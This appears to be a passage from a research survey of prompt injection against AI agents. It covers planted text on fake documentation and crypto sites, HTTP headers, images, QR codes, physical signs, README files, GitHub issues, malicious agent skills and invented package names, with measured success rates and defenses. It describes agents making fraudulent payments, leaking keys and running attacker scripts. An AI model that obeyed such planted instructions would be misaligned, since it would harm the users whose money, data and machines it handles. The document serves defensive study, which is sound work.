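The clearest criminal attempts are the two campaigns that Mascellino reported in July 2026. According to Zscaler's own report, the first used websites posing as software documentation. One site described a Python library that does not exist, and its author had filled the page with search terms so that a developer's agent would find it when looking for installation help. Hidden text and structured data on the page stated that the agent had to buy a $3 license to clear an error. The page accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it displayed a fake key after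 a cryptocurrency payment.

The scam fits a coding agent's routine work, since reading documentation, meeting an error and obtaining a key are normal steps in a programming task. The $3 charge is also small enough to pass without much thought. The page offered human visitors the same purchase. Zscaler found ten code repositories by the same author, each linking to a similar site.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it on the page with 26 models. It had no spending limit, but the test used no real money. The agent made the payment when running on four of the models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had instructed the agent to operate independently, whereas many commercial agents would have asked the user before paying.

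The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site described it as the official one and included instructions for AI systems to rank it first. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. An agent that checked the address against a source it already trusted would probably have avoided the mistake.

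### Headers, a year later

Khodayari and colleagues found planted text in the response headers of about 1,640 hosts, which would make headers the most widespread hiding place. But in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) found only 30 sites that sent planted instructions in their headers, and 22 of those were pranks. She read the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Of the 7,959 sites that addressed AI systems in their headers, nearly all were harmless, and 7,271 just told the AI where to find another resource, such as a guide to the site.

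The two studies' results are closer than they appear, because most of the 1,640 hosts came from the targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. In Common Crawl, the earlier study found planted text written by site operators, whether in headers or elsewhere, on 179 hosts, and it covered more than five times as many pages as Andrews did. The comparison is rough because the number of sites does not grow in proportion to the number of pages, but it gives no sign of a large rise or fall in such text over the year.

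Planted instructions also appear to be rare in files written for AI systems. Many sites now publish llms.txt, a short guide to their pages. Signals Corps read these files on 113,457 sites and found two with planted instructions. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of them and found "a few". Site owners who openly address AI systems seem mostly to want those systems to read their sites correctly.

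In October 2026, Andrews also tested whether headers can influence an agent, using three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Everyday jobs, such as checking whether a site was online, brought her test headers into the context, but the models did not act on them. When the user's request told the agent to follow the site's directions, however, the models obeyed the headers in seven of nine runs. Nine runs is a very small sample, and the user had in a sense given permission. But people do tell agents to follow a website's instructions, for example to install a program, and they would not expect those instructions to include text that no browser shows them.

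### What the scans miss

All of these searches undercount, and they miss some of the places where agents do much of their work. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid crawling, so it contains almost nothing from LinkedIn, Facebook or X. Google says people have observed planted instructions on social media, but it has left those for a separate study. The archive also lacks email, calendars and company documents. Many of the site owners most eager to deter AI may forbid crawling, which would make the count of defensive texts too low as well.

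The searches covered only text, so they could not find instructions inside images. They also relied on known phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss other languages, disguised wording and anything new. Common Crawl stores pages as the server sent them, without any text that a script adds once the page is open in a browser. Unit 42 lists adding text by script among the methods that attackers use.

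Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that tell an AI to abandon its task, which affects what their results seem to show about technique. They report that 99% of the instances they found directly give this instruction, and they conclude that attackers rarely use subtle persuasion. But a text like the office email that deceived ChatGPT, or a false claim that a license costs $3, need not contain any of those phrases, so the search could miss it. OpenAI's view that the most effective real attacks resemble the work of con artists could therefore be correct even if few such attacks appear in these figures.

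Scans can also miss hostile pages because of cloaking, in which a site serves one version of a page to AI agents and another to everyone else. A site that recognizes a crawler can send it a clean page and keep the hostile one for shopping agents. In Andrews's scan, 139 sites already sent a header indicating whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Such classification has legitimate uses, and she did not find that these sites changed their pages, though such changes could not be detected in an archive made by a single crawler.

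### Looking for a victim

None of the reports from Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler identifies a person or company that lost money or data because an agent followed instructions on a web page. Scanning web pages can find attempted attacks, but evidence that an attack harmed someone would be in an agent's logs or the victim's bank statements.

Zscaler's report comes closest to evidence of real losses. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the fake documentation page had received payments, but they were larger than the page demanded, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. The company says its tests show "measurable real-world impact", although it ran them in its own laboratory. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but an AI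 wrote that summary and Zscaler's report does not support the claim.

There is at least one possible case of an actual loss. The security company Rescana cites a LinkedIn post whose title alleges that someone used Morse code to trick AI agents into sending $175,000 in cryptocurrency. The title alone doesn't establish what happened or whether the message reached the agents through a web page, but the allegation is a good reason not to claim that nobody has been harmed. Losses may also go unreported, because a user may never notice a small payment and a company may prefer to keep a large one quiet.

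There is better evidence that agents in ordinary use act on what they read. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that agents inside corporate networks had installed code named in websites' llms.txt files. Researchers found 120 domains whose files referred to unregistered names, so a criminal could have registered one and used it to supply malware. An attacker could do this without hidden text or planted instructions, because the agent only has to trust a site's outdated documentation.

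## Images, QR codes and signs

Agents also process images, which the scans of the public web did not cover. Some web agents work from screenshots, and a shopping agent that opens the kettle's page may also examine the product photos the seller uploaded. An instruction on the box in one of those photos would reach the model without appearing in the page's source code.

### From the camera to the context

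A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Software often resizes the picture before a model processes it. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes two common approaches. A fixed-resolution system converts every picture to the same square size, so a large photograph loses much of its detail. A dynamic-resolution system resizes each picture based on the original, which largely preserves the scale of its contents.

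*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models handle a picture. A vision encoder, a network that processes images, turns the picture into a series of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers. A projection module then converts these tokens into the form that the language model uses for text. The language model receives the joined sequence [*v*; *p*], where *v* is the converted picture and *p* is the user's typed request, and predicts its answer from it. Words in a photograph therefore end up in the same sequence as the user's words, just as the text of a web page does.

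Some systems also run optical character recognition (OCR), which copies the words in a picture as text. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, argues that developers commonly treat this text as neutral and handle it much like something the user typed. He tested only text, so he has not measured how often this causes harm with pictures. Without OCR, a filter that searches text for planted instructions cannot check the words in a picture.

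### Three ways to put a message in a picture

An attacker can write legible words in an image, make small changes to its pixels, or prepare it so that a message appears only when software shrinks it. These methods differ in what the attacker must know about the target.

| Method | What a person sees | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Legible words | The words, if the person looks closely | Only that the model can read; it helps to guess the user's request |
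| Small pixel changes | The original picture, perhaps a little grainy | The inner workings of the model, or of similar ones |
| Message that appears after resizing | A picture without the message | Roughly how the system shrinks pictures |

Changing pixels takes the most knowledge. An attacker with a copy of a model can calculate how each pixel affects its answer, then slightly adjust thousands of pixels to push the model toward the answer they want. Companies do not release copies of closed models, so an attacker has to prepare the image on open models, which anyone can download, and hope it also works on the closed one.

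Putting legible text in an image is a much easier way to attack a model than computing pixel changes. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods, mainly on an open model with 72 billion parameters. It found that text had advantages on large models and needed little computing power.

### Words that the model can read

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco measured how legible the words in an image have to be for an attack to work. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, both as ordinary text and as images of black letters on a white background, and varied the size, sharpness and angle of the letters. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained anything that could help with the harmful purpose.

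With 6-pixel letters, between 0.3% and 24% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The success rate rose quickly up to 10 pixels and then leveled off, which suggests that size matters mainly because the model must be able to read the words. Heavy blur cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16.4% to 0.7%, but moderate blur made almost no difference for Mistral Large 3, where the rate was still 73.5%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for three of the models, but GPT-4o's fell only from 7.7% to 6.1%.

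GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied much less often with requests shown as pictures than with the same requests as text, even when the words were easy to read. GPT-4o's rate fell from 35.6% to 7.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 46.6% to 16.4%. Mistral Large 3 and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B complied with pictures nearly as often as with text, so an attacker could use pictures to avoid a text filter on those models with little loss of success.

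Balakrishnan and colleagues also propose a warning signal that takes little compute. An embedding model converts texts and pictures into lists of numbers, and the distance between two lists indicates how similar their contents are. Attacks succeeded more often when the distance between a picture and the text it contained was smaller, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.99. A defender could therefore flag pictures that are close to known planted instructions. But the correlations come from clear and degraded versions of hostile text, so they do not show how many harmless pictures this check would flag.

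The Cisco study tested only whether models answer harmful requests. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues), published in September 2026, tested whether an image can divert an agent from a task its user has set. The researchers added text to 100 document images and gave each image to models with an ordinary question about the document. In one test, the attacker's goal was to make the model disclose a private detail that the developer had instructed it to protect. In the other, the goal was to make the model call a particular tool, such as one that makes a payment, and an attempt counted as a success only if every argument was exactly right.

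| Model | Private detail disclosed | Tool called | Tool called, using an earlier method of writing in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |

The last column shows that writing an instruction in a picture usually failed on these models. The much higher rates come from an automated adaptive attacker that revised its text after each failure and could make up to 1,600 attempts per image. With a single attempt and no revision, Chen and colleagues' own method made Claude Opus 4.7 call the tool in 4% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32%. An attacker who puts a picture on a public page can't watch a stranger's agent fail and try again, but can practice on the same model beforehand.

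Attacks work less often when they are prepared on a different model or document from the one they target. Images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 call the tool in 20% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. When the researchers prepared the text against the target model but moved it to another document with a different question, the rates were 30% and 56%. A seller who knows neither which model a customer's agent uses nor exactly what she asked for would face both difficulties. The study did not report results for that combination.

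Chen and colleagues tested their attack only with images in the user's message, but a harness may pass a web image to the model as tool output. They expect the attack to work less well in that case because developers train models to give tool output less authority.

Whether the attack works with text that a person could easily miss also depends on the model. When the researchers faded the text until it almost matched the background, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped complying altogether, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the tool in 77% of cases.

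Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to the chat service Discord, where strangers may send it messages. OpenClaw warns its model not to follow instructions in outside material. In a simulated version, they tried to overwrite a file that OpenClaw loads into its instructions whenever it starts, so that the change would outlast the conversation. Text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A message combined with a picture succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then sent one message and one picture to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

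### Defenses against written words

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defenses on the images from the tool-calling test. The table gives the attack success rate for five of them.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tell the model that words in images are data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Compress the image heavily | 21% | 24% | 65% |
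| Halve the resolution, then enlarge the image again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Copy out the text, remove suspected instructions and add a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Copy out all the text and mark it as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Marking the copied text gave the most consistent results. It resembles spotlighting, which has had mixed results on text. The effectiveness of the other defenses depended heavily on the model, so a developer who tested one on Claude Opus 4.7 could badly misjudge how well it works on GPT-5.5. The test conditions also favored the defenses, because the attacker prepared every image against an undefended model and did not adapt to the defense.

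### Changes too small to notice

Attacks through small pixel changes are harder to spot than written words, but their published success rates of 60% to 80% may exaggerate the danger. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many such figures combine cases where the picture only disrupts the model's answer with cases where it makes the model say what the attacker wanted. For example, a changed picture can lead the model to describe a dog in a field as a jumble of text without producing the attacker's intended output.

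They measured the two separately. Their attack used seven target phrases, such as a web address or a request for payment details, and seven ordinary pictures. It could change each color value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then asked four open models harmless questions about the original and altered pictures and compared 6,615 pairs of answers.

The attack disturbed 66.4% of the answers, and a second model judged the change substantial or complete in 46.6%. But only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything even loosely related to the attacker's target, and only two (0.030%) contained the target phrase exactly or almost exactly.

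The average combines very different results across models. BLIP-2, an older model that accounted for a third of the pairs, showed no detectable change, even when the attacker had used it to prepare the image. On the other three models, the attack changed more than 99% of the answers but steered only about 1% as the attacker intended. Most of the successes came from screenshots and documents, where answering could involve copying out text. A web agent that works from screenshots sees many such images, so its risk could be higher than the average suggests.

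Yang and colleagues obtained a very different result. Their pixel changes made models carry out the attacker's task in 66.36% of cases, even though the attacker had no access to the model. The similarity to Liu and Lao's 66.4% is a coincidence, because that figure counts disturbed answers rather than successful steering. The results probably differ partly because Yang and colleagues' attacker knew the user's exact request and the original picture, while Liu and Lao prepared each picture to work with any of sixty questions. The methods and models also differ, so the two studies do not show how much each factor matters.

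Pixel changes have mostly failed against recent closed models. Chen and colleagues tested three such attacks, all prepared on other models. Two never succeeded, even with no limit on how much they could alter the image. The third succeeded in at most 1% of attempts to obtain a private detail and 10% of attempts to make the model call a tool.

Chen and colleagues suggest a mathematical reason why attacks carry over less easily between language models. Similar attacks often carry over between image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed number of categories, *K*. The attacker only has to move the picture from one category to another. A language model that chooses among *N* tokens can produce *N*<sup>*L*</sup> different answers of length *L*. With 100,000 tokens and an answer 20 tokens long, that is 10<sup>100</sup> possibilities, and a tool call may need one exact answer. An attack that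 produces this answer on one model can therefore fail on another that is only slightly different. This explanation is plausible but untested.

Attacks that make invisible changes to a picture have a much better chance of working when the attacker can download the model the agent runs on, because he can prepare the picture on an exact copy. Liu and Lao cite earlier work that succeeded at least 80% of the time on the open model LLaVA.

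### Messages that appear when a picture shrinks

When software shrinks a picture, it calculates each new pixel from several old ones. An attacker who can predict this calculation can alter the large picture so that words appear in the small one. The model receives the small picture, so it can be given text that the user doesn't see in the large one.

The security company Trail of Bits used this method to steal a user's data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). It also reported that the method worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant, the agent Genspark and other products. SecurityWeek notes that people using a command-line tool may never see the resized picture. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible on real products, but not how often it would succeed.

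*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a November study of 300 cases in which the message was unreadable in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. After extreme shrinking, the attack succeeded on four closed models 58.75% of the time on average. The rate fell to 17.68% when the picture was shrunk to 128 pixels on a side, 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336. The attack therefore matters mainly for systems that discard most of a picture's detail. A dynamic-resolution system should be less exposed, because it largely keeps the original scale.

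When Zhao and colleagues tested the pictures on web agents, the agents noticed the hidden instructions more often but did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases.

Trail of Bits recommends three fairly simple defenses, according to CyberInsider: refusing pictures above a certain size instead of shrinking them, showing users the picture that the model will receive, and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. The first conflicts with a defense against written words, which is to shrink the picture. Halving the resolution made the planted text harder for GPT-5.5 to read, but shrinking also makes these hidden messages readable. A developer who shrinks pictures should run any check for planted text on the resized picture.

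### QR codes

A QR code is a square grid of dark and light cells that encodes a short text, usually a web address. People cannot read the grid, but a decoder, such as the one in a phone's camera, turns it back into text and typically offers to open the link. A filter that examines only the text of an email or web page will miss the address because it is inside an image.

Decoding a QR code reveals the web address, but not what the page contains. Whoever controls the address can replace the page at any time without changing the printed code. A code on a poster may lead to a restaurant's menu when someone checks it in the morning and to a fake payment page that evening.

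#### Attacks on people

Criminals already widely use QR codes to attack people. *QRNet* (Harb, Trad and Chehab, 2026) cites Microsoft's count of QR phishing attacks, which rose from 7.6 million in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March. The security company ESET recorded about 100,000 detections a month in the first half of the year. The two companies presumably count different things among different customers, and neither counts victims.

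Harb and colleagues also cite a study in which 1,876 people looked at fraudulent payment requests. Only 13% recognized the fraud when the request was a QR code, compared with 46% when they could read the same information.

Most detectors of malicious QR codes decode the QR code and examine the address. They may compare the address with lists of known bad sites, follow its redirects or inspect the page it leads to. Other detectors classify the image of the code without decoding it, which avoids contact with a dangerous site. Harb and colleagues developed and tested one such detector, QRNet, on about a million codes, and it was 90.5% accurate. It recognized 90% of the malicious codes, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

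The method would cause many false alarms in daily use. In the collection, 57% of the codes were malicious, but if one code in a thousand were malicious, about 99 of every 100 warnings would be wrong. A picture of the code also contains no more information about the page behind it than the address does, because the pattern of cells depends only on the encoded text and a few formatting choices. If a criminal changes the page after printing the code, the picture stays the same.

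#### An assistant that shows its user a harmful code

*ChatGPhish*, a May 2026 report by the security company Permiso, describes an attack in which an AI assistant passes a QR code to a person. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page. When a user opens the page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarize it, ChatGPT produces a real summary, then a QR code beside a false notice that someone has added a new device to the user's account.

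Ordinary text planted in the page makes the model include the QR code in its answer, and the chat window then automatically loads the image from the attacker's server. The code itself does not affect the model. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Permiso as explaining that ChatGPT's website treats links and image addresses from the page it has just summarized as trusted. Loading the image also reveals to the attacker the user's IP address and when the user read the answer.

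If the user scans the QR code with her phone, the attack bypasses the protections her computer would apply to a normal link. On the computer, she could hover over the link to see its address, the browser might block a known bad site, and a password manager would not fill in a password at an unfamiliar one. She may also trust the notice more because it appears in ChatGPT's own window and style.

Permiso showed that the attack worked on a code repository and on an ordinary web page, but gave no success rate. It first reported the problem to OpenAI on April 29. OpenAI could not reproduce it from that report and eventually marked a fuller report as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso's timeline ends with publication on May 29 and lists no fix. An assistant could prevent this form of the attack by not loading pictures from addresses supplied by the page it is summarizing, or by clearly labeling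 those pictures as coming from that page.

#### Attacks on agents

So far, researchers have only proposed that QR codes could steer an agent. Balakrishnan and colleagues list QR codes, banners and dialog boxes among the places where an agent might encounter malicious text, but neither their experiments nor the other image experiments described here include QR codes. No published study seems to measure how often agents decode QR codes they encounter, follow the links or obey the text inside.

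For a QR code to work as an attack, the agent would first have to decode it, either through the model itself or with a separate program. Models read invisible characters far more often when they could run code, which suggests that a program would also make decoding a QR code much more likely. The agent would then have to obey the decoded text or open the link. From that point on, the evidence about ordinary untrusted text and web pages would apply.

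The QR code would still hide the message from a text scanner reading the original page, and it would let the attacker change the destination after someone had checked it. A harness could remove much of the first advantage by decoding every code itself and treating the result like any other link from a stranger. An agent may even be better placed than a person in one respect, because it can compare the decoded address or payee with the one its user intended before acting.

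### Signs in front of cameras

Robots, vehicles and smart glasses also use models that read text. A sheet of paper on a wall can carry an attack on them, and the attacker needs no account, website or access to the device. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with signs addressed to drones and vehicles. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works, describes it in its announcement as the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems that act in the physical world.

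In these systems, a model processes camera images and outputs a short decision, such as to stop or land, which other software carries out. The best version of the attack succeeded in 72.8% of simulated emergency drone landings, 81.8% of tests with the driving system DriveLM and 95.5% of tests with CloudTrack, which follows objects from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, it succeeded at least 87% of the time.

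Attacks with a plain sign often fail. In one example, a person held up a sign telling DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, and the system correctly decided to stop. The same word worked after the researchers changed the sign's appearance. The study's high success rates come from a search over wording and appearance. The attacker could also query the model in advance and knew the developer's instructions and the general scene, though not the exact image the camera would take.

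In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker with less information, who did not know what the user would ask and could not practice on the deployed system. They selected texts in advance and placed them on everyday objects such as posters and bags. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated tests. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time under changing distance, light and motion.

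These results come from research systems and do not mean that a poster can take control of an ordinary car. Ling and colleagues note that language models are still too slow for driving tasks where safety depends on an immediate response, so developers mostly use them to describe and interpret the scene. A sign also reaches only the machines that pass it, while a web page can reach agents anywhere, but an attacker can take the sign down afterwards and leave little evidence.

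In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses, which are already on sale. They then gave the photographs to 12 models with questions a wearer might ask, such as which way the exit is. They did not test the assistant that Meta supplies with the glasses.

Distance had the largest effect on how often models followed the planted text. Averaged across tasks, Qwen3-VL-235B followed it in 67% of cases at one meter and 29% at 2.5 meters, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 26% to zero. Dim light and an oblique view usually had smaller effects. Li and colleagues observe that larger models were often more susceptible. This may be partly because larger models are better at reading small or distant words. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception to the trend and was less susceptible than several smaller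 models.

The most worrying test involved a blind or partially sighted person asking whether it is safe to walk ahead. The scene contained stairs and, nearby, a printed text meant to make the model say the way was clear. The table shows how often selected models gave this false assurance before and after the researchers added a filter. It covers bright photographs taken from at most two meters away.

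| Model | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on about 26 photographs, so small differences mean little. No model was safe in every test. Gemini 3 Flash never gave the false assurance about the stairs, but it gave the wrong direction to an exit 54% of the time and followed instructions to describe a person negatively 92% of the time.

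Most of the printed texts were fairly obvious, and a sighted wearer could have read them. Li and colleagues also used texts in Chinese and German, which a wearer might see without understanding. A blind wearer might not know about the sign and would have the most trouble checking the answer.

The filter finds the text in a photograph, uses a second model to judge whether each piece is meant to instruct an AI, and blurs the suspicious pieces before the image reaches the main model. It leaves the rest alone because people who wear such glasses often need them to read signs. Li and colleagues did not test the filter against attackers who knew about it. They also warn that blurring too much could remove useful information. A real notice telling people to use the other staircase is also an instruction, so the filter could blur it and the wearer would miss it.

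## Code, documentation and add-ons read by coding agents

Software projects are full of legitimate instructions. A project's README, its introductory page, lists the commands a newcomer should run. Comments in the code warn programmers what not to change, and many projects now include an instruction file that coding agents load when they open the project. An agent has to follow much of this text to do its job. Because commands are normal in a README, a malicious one stands out less there than an instruction to a shopping agent would in a product review.

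Code can carry an attack even if the program has no flaw. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so the program can pass every test while one of its comments contains a planted instruction. A coding agent reads the comment along with the code, and it can run commands on a machine that holds the developer's files and passwords.

Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find and set up a popular Python project. The assistant reads the README and runs the setup. If someone has planted an instruction in the README, the assistant may also run the attacker's program. In July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported on a demonstration by 0DIN, a Mozilla security group, in which a clean-looking repository (a project's shared store of files) endangered Claude Code.

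### One task, from error to fix

A developer at the shop that sells the kettle might ask her agent, in one sentence, to fix an error on the checkout page. The agent then collects all other information itself.

| Step | What the agent reads | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the project | Instruction file, README, comments | Colleagues, and any outsider whose changes the project has accepted |
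| Load add-ons | Descriptions and instructions | Whoever published them |
| Run the program | The error message | Authors of outside code, or a customer whose input the message repeats |
| Search for help | Issue threads, forum answers, documentation | Anyone with an account or a website |
| Choose a package | A name on a page or in the model's memory | The page's author, or nobody if the model invented the name |
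| Install the package | The package's code and documentation | Whoever registered the name |

Instruction files are especially risky. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* that agents treat these files as trusted configuration, even though they arrive with the rest of a downloaded project. An agent searching for help can also reach a page like the fake documentation Zscaler found, and a forum post could imitate the agent's own data, as in the attacks by Choi and colleagues. If outside text leads an agent to install a malicious Python or JavaScript package, the package can run an attacker's code during installation.

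### Repositories and issues

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an issue is a thread in which people report a bug or ask for a change. Anyone with an account can usually open one on a public project. Some projects automatically start an agent when an issue is opened, so an outsider can get the agent to read their text without anyone's approval.

Microsoft (2026) found a flaw in one such agent, Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub. The agent read issues, comments and descriptions of proposed changes. Anthropic had kept secret keys from the commands the agent ran, but not from the separate tool it used to read files. An instruction planted in an issue or comment could therefore get the agent to read the project's secret key for Anthropic's models, and possibly other passwords. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the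 sensitive system files. Microsoft began this research after seeing attempted prompt injections in public repositories.

In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported similar weaknesses in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, which researchers had tested in the three companies' own repositories. Text in a single issue led Claude Code to run the researchers' code and exposed keys for GitHub and Anthropic. The companies shipped similar default settings to their customers, so customers who changed nothing could have had the same weaknesses.

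### Package names that models invent

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under one of these made-up names and wait for someone to install it on a model's advice.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado documented the problem in 2023. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the attack got the name slopsquatting in April 2025, during a conversation about the registries' logs of failed requests. These logs show which nonexistent packages people try to install, and so which names would be most useful to an attacker.

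In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They took some of their programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow and had a model write the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with at least 21.7% for open models. In all, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

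These models are now more than two years old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked their answers against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for strong open models.

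Many packages have one name for installation and another for use in code. Programmers install the Python imaging library as Pillow, for example, but refer to it in their code as PIL. Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct uses of the second name as inventions. Removing these and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries block some names. A survey of this size to find such names costs only about $1,160.

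So far, few people seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, strangers registered 25 within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

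Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed public for those six months. Strangers did not register these names noticeably more often than unpublished ones, although only a large difference would have been detectable.

The models in both studies answered from memory, while an agent can look up a package name before installing it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieving information before answering cut the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some of them very small. But a lookup can only show that a package exists. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an invented name passes this check once an attacker has registered it.

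In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), small models running on local computers recommended 823 packages, and a classifier flagged 179 of them as inventions. About half of those did not exist, and the rest existed but had registry records that looked suspicious. Not all the flagged names are traps, since they include one that belongs to Mozilla and the old name of a real project.

Models invent the names of repositories too. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), researchers asked coding assistants to download particular repositories. For some combinations of repository and model, the assistant went to a nonexistent repository every time. In tests of the complete attack, the agent used its tools and ran the researchers' code in 20% to 65% of trials. These rates depend heavily on which repository the user requests, so they do not describe ordinary use, but they show that having tools does not by itself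 prevent the mistake.

The security company Aikido describes a case in which an invented package name spread without an attacker. A model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into react-codeshift. The name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written add-ons for coding agents. People copied the files, and agents that read them tried to install the package. Anyone who registered the name could have run code on those agents' machines. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered it in January 2026 to keep attackers from using it. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* says that agents were still trying to install the package every day. Eriksen's registration protects only this name, and the copied files still contain the instruction to install it.

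### Skills from open directories

The 47 files were skills, a type of add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular job. According to *SkillScreen* (2026), a skill begins with its name and a description of when to use it, followed by plain-language instructions. It may also include scripts and reference documents, which the agent can load as it works. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that an attacker can use each part. A misleading description makes the agent more likely to choose the skill, the instructions can redirect the agent, and the scripts can contain ordinary malware.

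People share skills through open directories, which often list them without security review. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two directories in January 2026 for *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious features, which narrowed the set to 4,287 skills. They then ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

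An installed skill typically runs with all of the user's permissions and little or no confirmation. One of the 157 malicious skills was presented as a calculator but gave its author remote control of the user's machine. About two thirds tried to obtain passwords or keys. A single attacker, who imitated well-known brands, had published more than half of the 157. After Liu and colleagues reported the skills, the directories removed them all.

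These directories probably contained more malicious skills than the tests confirmed. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and when the researchers reviewed a sample of the unconfirmed suspicious skills, 1.9% were attacks that needed more time. If that sample is representative, the tests missed about 80 malicious skills.

The 157 are only 0.16% of the collection, but other directories have had a much larger share of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by Cisco that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the directory ClawHub, about a fifth of all the skills there. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on where she gets her skills.

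### Why malware scanners miss prose

Malware scanners look for known malicious code or for operations that few legitimate programs need. An English sentence contains neither, even if an agent that follows it will do the same damage as malware.

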